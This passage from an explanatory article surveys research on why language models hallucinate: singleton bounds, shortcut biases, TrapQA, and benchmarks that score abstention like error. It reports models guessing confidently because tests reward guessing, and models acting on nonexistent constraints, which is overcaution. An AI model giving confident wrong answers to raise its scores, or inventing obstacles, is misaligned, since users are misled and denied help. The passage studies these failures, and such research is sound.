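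### Facts that nobody can guess

The bound so far depends on how badly the model classifies answers, which Kalai and colleagues can calculate for arbitrary facts. They assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a set of possible answers and independently of every other question. A training example either gives the correct answer or abstains.

If the training text never answers a question, the trained model cannot depend on the answer, so the proof can treat the answer as if it were drawn at random after training. Suppose the model, used as a classifier, accepts 100 of the 365 dates as valid for Joan Tremlett. It then rejects the correct date with probability 265/365 and, on average, accepts 100/365 of the wrong dates. The correct date and the wrong dates each count for half of the test, so the expected misclassification rate is half of 265/365 + 100/365, or exactly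 one half. The result is the same however many dates the model accepts.

The model therefore does no better than a coin toss on questions it has not seen answered. Its overall misclassification rate is at least about half the missing mass, and the factor of two in the theorem turns this back into the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates. The full result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

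err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The third term allows for chance in the training sample. With a singleton rate of 0.2 and 364 wrong dates, the numbers are:

| | 1 million examples | 100 million examples |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton rate | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Less 2/364 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Less the sampling term | 0.118 | 0.015 |
| Lower bound, before subtracting δ | 0.077 | 0.180 |

An example here is a question with its answer, not a token. With 100 million examples, the bound is about 0.18, close to the rule of thumb that a singleton rate of 20% means an error rate of at least 20%. With 1 million, it is about 0.08, and with 100,000 it falls below zero. The calibration term δ must be subtracted from these figures, so a δ of 0.1 would lower the 0.18 to 0.08.

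The bound can't be much higher for calibrated models in general. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple algorithm that memorizes every answer in the training text and guesses evenly among the possible answers to any other question. The algorithm is perfectly calibrated, and with 100 million examples its error rate is almost certainly no more than 0.201. Kalai and Vempala had already given a similar algorithm for their own bound. A real model can still do worse. For example, invented references to books and articles need another explanation, because most publications appear in the training text many times.

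The theorem also shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text would not be enough. A calibrated model abstains about as often as the people who wrote the text, and people who write about a stranger's birthday have usually looked it up. The model therefore learns to answer such questions with a date.

### Experiments with singletons and repetition

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested these relationships on small models whose training data they could control. "Monofact" is another name for a singleton. They started with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. The facts were lines from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. The researchers set the singleton rate by changing how often facts were repeated. Each model learned from 10,000 lines and then generated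 10,000 new ones.

As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false lines rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. For perfectly calibrated models, the bound would require nearly all lines to be false at the top of this range. The bigram models produced far fewer false lines, but they were not perfectly calibrated, and their miscalibration increased with the singleton rate.

Miao and Kearns then made some of the models less calibrated, without changing the singleton rate, by counting some of the training lines twice. Doing this to 312 lines, about 6% of the training set, halved the hallucination rate in some cases. Counting every line twice had no effect, because it left the proportions unchanged. Miao and Kearns suggest that repetition moves probability towards facts the model has learned well and away from the uncertain region where true and false statements look alike.

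For a more realistic test, they trained four existing language models further on 10,000 invented biographies, each containing facts such as a birth date, a hometown and an employer. Singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and the models hallucinated less at lower rates. In one run with T5-Small, at a singleton rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times in the last third of training reduced hallucination by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, whereas without the repetition it would have kept improving slowly.

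However, the 40% figure is a poor guide to chatbots, because T5 has separate parts for reading the input and writing the output, while most current chat models use a single part for both, as GPT-2 does. In the two GPT-2 models that Miao and Kearns tested, repetition late in training increased hallucination, and repetition at the start reduced it by only 8–10%. This is compatible with the theorem, which allows a miscalibrated model to hallucinate less but does not require it to. The experiments support the link between singletons and hallucination more strongly than the use of miscalibration as a remedy.

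### How much depends on the premises

Some of the theory's premises are unrealistic but probably harmless. It assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact has only one wording, and that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training examples. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucination when these conditions fail, which is plausible, since a model can also repeat false statements it has read. The one-wording assumption does make the theory harder to apply, because counting the singletons in a real training text would require a program that recognizes when differently worded sentences state the same fact, such as a birthday.

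The premise that unseen facts are impossible to guess matters more. Kalai and Vempala note that a model might hallucinate less about people whose lunches are predictable. The bound also depends on how probability is spread over the unseen facts. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, distinguish the 2023 paper's result that a calibrated model must hallucinate at all from its result that the rate of hallucination is about equal to the missing mass. If some unseen statements can be much more probable than others, the paper's bound no longer guarantees any hallucination once the training text is large enough compared with the number of possible statements. Kalai and Vempala avoid this by assuming that the training text gives no reason to think any unseen statement is more probable than another.

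Many scientific facts are neither arbitrary nor certain. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues trained two openly available models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, to propose a material's chemical formula from its elements, its properties and a partial description of its crystal structure. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of a materials database, and the test used formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 copy. The researchers varied from 0 to 100% the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once.

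The models found more of the new formulas as this share rose. The same happened in a second task involving edits to DNA sequences. When the researchers tested gpt-oss-20b on held-out formulas from the 2024 copy, correct and incorrect new proposals both became more common. If each plausible proposal has an even chance of being true, a model will make, on average, one discovery for every hallucination. If the chance is one in ten, it will make one discovery for every nine hallucinations. Under the original assumptions, a model would almost never guess an unseen fact correctly, which is true for birthdays.

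The singletons in this study differ slightly from those in the theorem because they are combinations of elements, and one combination can include several materials. The test also counts a proposal as a discovery only if it exactly matches a recorded formula, so some apparent hallucinations may be valid materials that nobody has recorded. Still, the results suggest that the singleton rate measures how far a model's output goes beyond its training text, and that the subject determines how often that new output is correct.

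The theorem's most limiting premise is that the model is calibrated. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates. It uses a database to answer a fixed set of questions and a calculator for arithmetic, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. A model that repeats random passages from error-free training text never writes a falsehood either. Both are consistent with the theorem because they are miscalibrated. If the singleton rate is 0.2, the model that repeats passages assigns zero probability to the roughly 20% of true statements missing from its training text, so its δ is also about 0.2 and the bound falls to about zero. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Post-training can make a model less calibrated and more truthful, although tests that reward guessing work against this.

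### Other arguments that hallucination is inevitable

Some researchers use the theory of computation to make a stronger claim. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) applies a method that goes back to the mathematician Georg Cantor. The paper numbers all possible models and all possible questions, then defines the "truth" so that the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's answer, and so on. Under this definition, every model is wrong on at least one question.

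The proof shows that no model is right under every conceivable version of the truth. It can't be used to estimate how often a model will be wrong about the actual world, because the correct answers were chosen to differ from those of the models on the list. It also counts "I don't know" as wrong if the constructed answer is something else.

Mohsin and colleagues give a second argument, based on the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this correctly for every program. A model that must answer yes or no will therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs, but a model that replied "I don't know" to the difficult cases would avoid these errors. Neither argument explains why a model gives Einstein's birthday correctly but invents Joan Tremlett's.

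A third argument, closer to the singleton theorem, comes from Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis and colleagues (2025), who study a trade-off between validity (producing no invalid output) and breadth (being able to produce the full range of valid output). As Kalai and colleagues summarize these results, for many kinds of language, a model that generalizes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid output or be unable to produce some valid output. The database of fixed answers has validity but lacks breadth. Unlike the singleton theorem, this result, as they summarize it, gives no hallucination rate to compare with a count of facts in the training text.

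### Do the errors cluster?

The statistical argument implies that a model should be reliable on facts that its training text often repeats, such as the capitals of countries, and unreliable on facts that appear rarely or never. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, instead describe AI errors as coming at seemingly random times, "without any clustering around particular topics". A model may be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to produce the claim that cabbages eat goats. They contrast this with people, who tend to make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge, so that one error in calculus suggests others will follow.

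A model's errors can be concentrated in rare facts and still look scattered when sorted by topic, because every subject has rare facts. Birthdays are a single topic, but a model will probably get Einstein's right and Joan Tremlett's wrong. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what the abbreviation "PGGB" stands for. The assistants gave three different wrong answers, from statistics, finance and shopping, and a user who didn't know how rare the abbreviation was would have had no warning.

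If the theory is right, models resemble people more than Schneier and Sanders suggest, since models' errors about arbitrary facts also lie at the edge of what they have learned. Users have trouble telling when a model has reached that edge because its tone doesn't change. The theory does not cover the example of the cabbages and goats, which involves common knowledge. Schneier and Sanders give no count of errors by topic or rarity, but Miao and Kearns found more false statements where more facts were singletons, at least in small models with artificial data.

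## Why a model misstates facts it has learned

The rare-fact bound applies to facts missing from the training text, but models also misstate facts they have learned. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates facts a model never stored from facts it stored but cannot produce. Leading models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts in the test. They still failed to recall 26–34% of the facts when they answered directly, and 11–12% when they could reason first. More than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors were failures of recall.

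In such cases the model gives a wrong answer more probability than the right answer it has stored. One explanation is that a phrase or association very common in the training text can outweigh a rarer one that fits the question better.

### Accuracy and the probability of the answer

This idea goes back to *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), which predicted that models would do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even in tasks where probability should be irrelevant. One test used rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Decoding it is mechanical, so a strange sentence is no harder to decode than an ordinary one.

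GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", but only 13% of scrambled ones, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Its mistakes could be fluent, as when "Annathon writes to our Copyright Users" came out as "Annabeth writes to our Prophetic Users".

McCoy and colleagues explain the result with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

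The first factor on the right measures how well an output fits the input, and the second how probable the output is as a piece of text. Only one sentence fits a given cipher text, so the first factor alone should determine the answer. But a trained network only estimates that factor, and it gives a little probability to sentences that don't fit. Suppose the estimate is 0.9 for the correct but odd sentence and 0.01 for a wrong but natural one. If the natural sentence is 1,000 times as probable in ordinary text, the product of the two factors is about 11 times as large for the wrong sentence. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models behave as if they carried out this calculation, not that they actually do.

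The frequency of the task matters too. GPT-4 was better at rot-13 than at rot-2, which shifts letters by two places and is about 60 times rarer on the web. It correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, improved on this. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that OpenAI's o1 did about equally well on the common and rare versions of five tasks. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy. But when the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1 did better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least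 probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

DeepSeek-R1, another early reasoning model, solved a similar decoding task in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), but it often questioned its answer because the text "does not make sense in English". It failed at encoding. Reasoning reduced these two models' tendency to favor probable text but did not eliminate it.

### The key-task model

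Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the idea to everyday questions. In their account, a model handles a prompt in two steps. It picks out a key, which is a feature that indicates what kind of question this is, and then retrieves a task, which is what to do about it. The probability of an answer is a weighted average over all pairs of keys and tasks:

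P(y | z) = Σ P(k, t | z) × P(y | z; k, t)

Here z is the prompt, y the answer, k a key and t a task. Each pair starts with a weight π(k, t), which is its frequency in the training text. The theory then compares two paths. The correct path (k\*, t\*) leads to the right answer y\*, and a more frequent shortcut path (kₛ, tₛ) leads to a wrong answer yₛ:

P(yₛ | z) / P(y\* | z) ≳ [π(kₛ, tₛ) / π(k\*, t\*)] × [P(yₛ | z; kₛ, tₛ) / P(y\* | z; k\*, t\*)]

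The sign ≳ means "at least roughly". The shortcut wins if the right-hand side is greater than 1.

One of their examples is a question that became popular in February 2026, about whether someone who wants a clean car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), the person who first posted it tried Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The shortcut key is "50 meters", which goes with choosing transport by distance, while the correct key is "car wash", which goes with checking what the errand requires.

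Suppose the distance path is four times as frequent as the other in the training text, and each path leads to its own answer with probability 0.9. The ratio of the two answers' probabilities is then 4 × 1 = 4, and the model gives "walk" a probability of 0.72 and "drive" 0.18.

The other example asks whether Albert Einstein or Enrico Fermi is the physicist who made major contributions but "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". The answer is Fermi. The model has found the relevant phrase, but texts that mention special relativity nearly always connect it with Einstein, so that association can outweigh the word "not". Hu and colleagues call the car-wash error key-selection bias and the Einstein error task-retrieval bias. Both cases are illustrations, and nobody has counted the paths in a real training text.

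### Does the prompt shift the balance?

For a question with two options, it is a reasonable simplification to assume that only two paths get much probability, that neither path leads to the other's answer, and that the shortcut path is at least as confident as the correct one. The theory's strong assumption is that the prompt does not shift the balance between the two candidates. If the shortcut is by definition the more frequent path and nothing in the prompt can count against it, the conclusion follows almost immediately. In the Einstein example, this amounts to assuming that the model ignores the "not".

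The proof also drops a ratio of normalizing constants on the grounds that it is bounded. If this ratio is well below 1, the shortcut can lose despite being more frequent.

Hu and colleagues offer a weaker version in which the prompt can multiply or divide the weight of each path by up to B. The shortcut is then sure to win only if its advantage in frequency exceeds B². With B = 2, it must be more than four times as frequent, so the fourfold advantage in the car-wash example is not quite enough. With B = 10, it must be more than 100 times as frequent. This version is more believable, but using it to predict a particular error requires measuring both B and the frequencies.

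An experiment in *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the prompt affects the answer. The researchers varied the distance in the car-wash question from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and recorded how seven openly available models divided their probability between "walk" and "drive". For comparison, they did the same with a trip to a coffee shop, where only distance should affect the choice. A model that fully accounted for needing the car at the car wash would favour driving there at every distance.

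Instead, the preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both trips. Making the destination a car wash lowered this preference by a roughly constant amount, between 2.0 and 10.1 in log-odds depending on the model, which divided the odds of "walk" by between about 7 and 24,000. The strong assumption is therefore false, since the prompt does shift the balance. But for six of the seven models the shift was too small at short range, and these models switched to driving only at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, got the question right largely because it had little preference for walking even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away.

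The surrounding prompt can also change which answer the model gives. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a small study of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model recommended driving in all 100 trials when the prompt contained only an instruction to reason in a fixed structure. When the same instruction was placed inside two longer prompts, the model recommended driving in 0 of 20 trials with one and 6 of 20 with the other.

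### TrapQA

Hu and colleagues built a test called TrapQA to find out whether models have the facts they fail to use. Its larger part has 2,925 questions about scientists. They selected the most similar pairs from the Wikipedia-linked profiles of 9,090 scientists. For each pair, Gemini then wrote a description that fitted both people, followed by one fact that ruled out one of them. A typical question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lectureship and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The options are Edward Witten and Albert Einstein, and the answer is Witten.

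In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model two yes-or-no questions, called probes: whether Einstein received the prize and whether Witten did. They also repeated the main question with both scientists' profiles in the prompt. No model could search the web.

| Model | Reasoning | Errors, names only | Errors, profiles supplied | Share of names-only errors with both probes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
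| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.90% | 0.17% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.22% | 0% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Off | 37.23% | 3.38% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | On | 10.56% | 0% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 2.50% | 0% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 3.15% | 0% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.76% | 0% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.26% | 0% | 53% |

The models evidently understood the questions, since they made almost no errors when given the profiles. They had also learned many of the facts. In six of the eight settings, the model had answered both probes correctly in more than half of the cases it got wrong. Lucky guesses can't explain much of this, because a model that guessed at both probes would get both wrong about as often as both right, and both were wrong in at most 5.5% of the errors. Gemini helped write the questions, so its low error rates call for some caution.

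Whether frequency is the reason is less certain. In all eight settings, models made fewer mistakes when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, the opposite of what would happen if they simply favoured famous names. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, for example, was wrong on 8.2% of those questions and 13.5% of the rest. Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut must be a link between a person and a particular award, institution or role. That is plausible, but they could not count such links without access to the training texts, and fame was their only measure related to frequency.

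A model can also be consistently and confidently wrong about something it has learned, whereas the birthday it invents for Joan Tremlett changes from one attempt to the next. On the scientist questions, methods based on signs of uncertainty in a small Llama model scored between 0.53 and 0.58 at telling wrong answers from right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

The other part of TrapQA has 500 everyday questions, each with two options. In one, a mechanic needs to read the serial plate on a mower and try a key in its fuel cap, and the user asks whether to drive the mower to the repair bay or walk there without it. Gemini chose the wrong option on 3.6% of the questions, GPT-5.2 on 8.8%, Claude on 16.2% and DeepSeek without reasoning on 36.4%.

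A model can answer such a question correctly without noticing the constraint if it tends to choose the more cautious option. To test for this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 scenarios in two versions, with and without a hidden constraint, for example by replacing a heavy couch with a lamp. Claude Opus 4.6 essentially never missed a real constraint, but it acted on a nonexistent one in 18% of trials. Across ten models this happened in 12–39% of trials, compared with 10% for people. TrapQA's everyday questions aren't paired in this way, so their error rates may make some models look better than they are.

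*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test of 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, padded with irrelevant numbers. The best of 12 models avoided the error in 54.8% of cases. The researchers selected requests that had already fooled a model, so this rate is of little use for judging ordinary use. A more informative result is that GLM-5.1 pointed out the problem but went along with the request anyway in 44% of cases. When the researchers removed the framing of the task, models that had failed in this way could often state the relevant common sense.

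### Comparing two quantities

In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked language models questions such as "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" They also asked for each river's length, to check every choice against the model's own numbers. They tested ten models, with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights, on ten quantities, including the populations of cities and the hotness of peppers.

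Had the models simply compared their own numbers, they would have been right more often. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave more accurate numbers than some much bigger models but did worse at the comparisons. Lehmann and colleagues found three superficial cues that influenced the choice:

- The order of the names had the largest effect. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position it favoured.
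- Popularity had a smaller effect. Models were 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to be right when the larger item was also the better known.
- Association with words such as "longest" had the weakest effect, typically a factor of 1.05 to 1.15.

A simple formula based on these cues predicted the smallest models' choices better than the models' own numbers did. The largest models relied more on their numbers, especially when the numbers were accurate or far apart. Reasoning before answering raised the Qwen3 models' accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points, but some of them seemed to choose an answer first and then produce numbers to fit it.

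The study supports the general claim that models can learn a fact and not use it, but it only partly fits the key-task model. The popularity and association cues could come from frequent patterns in the training text, but the order of two names in a prompt is not a fact about rivers that a model could have overlearned.

### Falsehoods copied from the training text

Models can also be wrong because the training text is wrong. Suppose seven in ten passages that complete the sentence "People use … of their brains" repeat the myth that the figure is 10%. A model that fits this text perfectly gives the myth a probability of 0.7. TruthfulQA, a test that Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2022, measures how often models repeat falsehoods like this.

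A copied falsehood differs from the errors in TrapQA because the model gives the same wrong answer when asked directly. It also differs from an invented birthday because the false statement appears in the training text, often many times.

### Poor representation

A model may also be badly suited to its subject. The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, for example, predicted each word from only the two before it. Kalai and colleagues consider the sentences "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…", which should end in "her mind" and "his mind". A trigram model predicts the next word from "out of" alone, so it must give "her" the same probability, p, in both sentences. If those are the only two endings, it is wrong with probability 1 − p on the first sentence and p on the second. Its average error rate over the two sentences is one half, whatever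 p is and however much text it learned from.

Kalai and colleagues see letter counting as a modern example, because language models process tokens rather than letters. But when McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that are single tokens, both got more than 99% right, so the models had information about the letters. GPT-4 still counted 30 letters in a string of 29. McCoy and colleagues note that 30 is much more common in text than 29, so this may be another case of a model giving a probable answer instead of the correct one. Tokens may make counting harder, but they may not be the only reason for the mistakes.

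Invented references, a prominent kind of hallucination, are more puzzling because few publications should appear only once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database does. References may also be hard to reproduce because all of their many details have to be right. A model that gets each of ten details right with an independent probability of 0.95 will produce a fully correct reference only about 60% of the time.

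### Do representation failures count as distributional errors?

By the definition used so far, these errors come from the learned distribution, since the trigram model gives substantial probability to a wrong ending while its code runs as written. Errors caused by the way a tokenizer splits words also count, even though the tokenizer is code. Changing the tokenizer alone would not correct an existing model's answers, because the model's weights fit the old tokens. The developer would have to train the model again, as with a faulty training objective.

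The term can mislead, however, if it suggests that the training text is to blame. McCoy and colleagues distinguish three influences on a model: the task it trains on, the text it learns from and the architecture of the network. All three shape the learned distribution. A model can fit the text well and still misstate a birthday that the text never mentions. The trigram model, by contrast, is wrong because it fits the text badly, even though the text makes the right answer clear. A count of singletons would not predict its errors, and more text of the same kind would not reduce them.

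## Why later training leaves models guessing

Post-training could still stop a model from inventing birthdays, despite the bound on rare facts. Santosh Vempala, a co-author of Kalai and colleagues, said in a talk on their work that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. Post-training has reduced hallucination considerably, but assistants still guess. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models, since most tests give "I don't know" a score of zero, the same as a wrong answer.

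### Guessing always scores at least a little

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Abstaining is then never the best response, and the proof takes two lines:

1. An abstention scores 0, whatever the correct answer is.
2. Some answer has a probability p > 0 of being correct, so giving it has an expected score of p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, which is more than 0.

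The proof assumes a finite number of possible answers, at least one of which the grader accepts. The result holds however small p is. In the made-up table for Joan Tremlett, the model gave 1 January a probability of 0.014, so by the model's own estimate that guess is worth 0.014 points, while "I don't know" is worth none.

Kalai and colleagues show the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions:

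| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

Most leaderboards give no credit for expressing uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential tests and found only one, WildBench, that gives even minimal credit. Another model grades each WildBench response from 1 to 10. The suggested scores are 3 or 4 for a response that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair one with factual errors, so a hallucination may still score higher than "I don't know". The programming test SWE-bench gives the same score to a faulty repair and an admission that the model couldn't find a repair.

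### From test scores to weights

Kalai and colleagues argue that test scores affect models indirectly, because developers use them to choose data, training methods and the version they release. They reason that a method that replaces wrong guesses with abstentions looks worse if it also loses a few correct answers. This is plausible, but they did not measure how often developers have rejected such a method.

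Reinforcement learning can encourage guessing more directly. If developers reward correct answers and give abstentions the same reward as errors, the two-line proof also applies to the reward, and training makes guesses more probable. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) cite a warning by Song and colleagues (2025) that reinforcement fine-tuning can make models less likely to refuse unanswerable questions.

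OpenAI's 2023 plots for GPT-4, now mainly of historical interest, show that calibration on multiple-choice questions got worse after reinforcement learning. They are weak evidence for the trade-off that Vempala sees in them, in which post-training reduces both hallucination and calibration, as the theory predicts. A model can lose calibration by abstaining where people would have answered or by becoming overconfident, and a multiple-choice test without an "I don't know" option can't detect abstention.

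### Fine-tuning on new facts

Instruction tuning can also teach a model to guess, even if nobody grades its answers. Suppose someone writing sample responses looks up an obscure surveyor's birthday and includes it in one. If the model did not learn that date in pretraining, the example trains it to produce a date it has no basis for.

Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned a model to answer questions from memory and varied the share of examples that contained facts new to it. The model learned these examples much more slowly than those consistent with its existing knowledge. As it eventually learned them, its tendency to hallucinate increased linearly. The researchers conclude that models get most of their factual knowledge from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use it more efficiently.

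Later studies suggest two ways this happens. Kang and colleagues (2024) found that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions the way its fine-tuning examples answered them. If those examples gave dates, the model will answer a question about Joan Tremlett with a date, and if they said "I don't know", it should be more likely to abstain. Sun and colleagues (2025) found that the names in newly learned answers become much more probable even in unrelated contexts, so a new fact can turn up as the wrong answer to another question. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), which summarizes these studies, points out that most of this research mixed different types of knowledge during training and tested only answers from memory. Its own experiments separate the types and add other tasks.

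### How a penalty sets a threshold

Exam boards have long discouraged guessing by taking off points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs L points, a guess with probability p of being correct has an expected score of

p − L × (1 − p)

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). The penalty therefore sets a confidence threshold:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Guess only if the probability of being right is above | Expected score of a guess that is 60% likely to be right |
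|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

A test can set the same thresholds by giving partial credit for abstaining. With 0.75 points for "I don't know" and no penalty for errors, guessing is again worthwhile only above 75%. For Joan Tremlett, the model's best guess has a probability of 0.014, so abstaining is better once the penalty for a wrong date exceeds about 0.014 points.

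No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an abbreviation does less harm than overstating how many people an elevator can carry. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't quantify the differences. A model can't adjust to a penalty it isn't given, so Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, which state the scoring in the question itself. For example, a question might state that a wrong answer loses one point and that the model should abstain if its answer is less than 50% likely to be right.

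A threshold works only if the model's confidence roughly matches its accuracy. It will stop a model from guessing among 365 dates that all look about equally likely, but not from answering "Einstein" with 95% confidence when the answer is "Fermi".

### An experiment with four models

Kalai and colleagues tested whether the scoring rule affects which methods look worth adopting. In February 2026 they gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without a consistency check. In the check, the model answered each question twice, independently, and then judged whether the answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer; otherwise it abstained.

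The table gives each result without the check and then with it. Each share of wrong answers is the published accuracy minus the published score with a penalty of 1.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Wrong answers, scoring not stated | Score, penalty of 1 stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.44 → 0.14 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
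| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.47 → 0.15 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.30 → 0.20 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1, the check raised every model's score.

The penalty accounts for most of this reversal. When Kalai and colleagues applied the same penalty without telling the models, the check still raised Gemini's score from 0.43 to 0.52 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the penalty also made the models more careful even without the check, raising Grok's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18.

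The four models did not become careful enough. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, they all scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

Open rubrics also helped when there was no penalty. When Gemini was told to make its best guess, its accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.73 with the check. This check differed from the earlier one because Gemini couldn't abstain when its two answers disagreed, so it chose the better one.

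With the same instruction, GPT-5-mini left only 1.5% of questions unanswered, down from 63.2%, and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were correct, so GPT-5-mini had been abstaining mostly on questions it would have got wrong. A leaderboard based on ordinary accuracy would have penalized it for abstaining.

The experiment shows that a different scoring rule would favour a method that reduces hallucination. It does not show that training with open rubrics produces a more reliable assistant, because the study did not train any of the models this way. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so tests without one are closer to ordinary use. Their three categories of correct, wrong and abstained leave out answers such as "I would guess 1 January", which may be more useful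 than any of the three.

### What a "hallucination rate" divides by

Published hallucination rates range from a few percent to more than 90%, partly because they measure different things.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models must answer from memory, without search tools (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The test's hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including abstentions and partial answers. It estimates how often a model answers when it should have abstained.

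The current version of the test dates from October 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 leads it, with 79% of its answers correct and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so about 12% of its answers were wrong. That is about 57% of the 21% that were not correct, which makes its hallucination rate about 57%. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. Another small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had a rate of 1% on an earlier version of the test, according to Artificial Analysis. A model that refused every question would have a rate of zero, so a low rate does not show how much a model knows.

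Descriptions of the test sometimes use the wrong denominator for the hallucination rate. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defines the rate as wrong answers divided by total answers, and reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro. Under that definition, right and wrong answers would add up to 142% of the total, which is impossible. The correct denominator is the 46% of questions that the model didn't answer correctly. Wrong answers then make up about 40% of all questions, which fits the model's reported net score of 13.

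Two releases from the same company show how closely guessing and accuracy can be linked. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy it had measured up to then, 67.2%, compared with 65.4% for Claude Fable 5. The hallucination rate had also risen, from 63.6% to 72.6%. Wrong answers rose from about 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions, so the net score, correct answers minus wrong ones, did not change. The newer model ranks higher on accuracy alone but would rank lower if each wrong answer lost 3 points.

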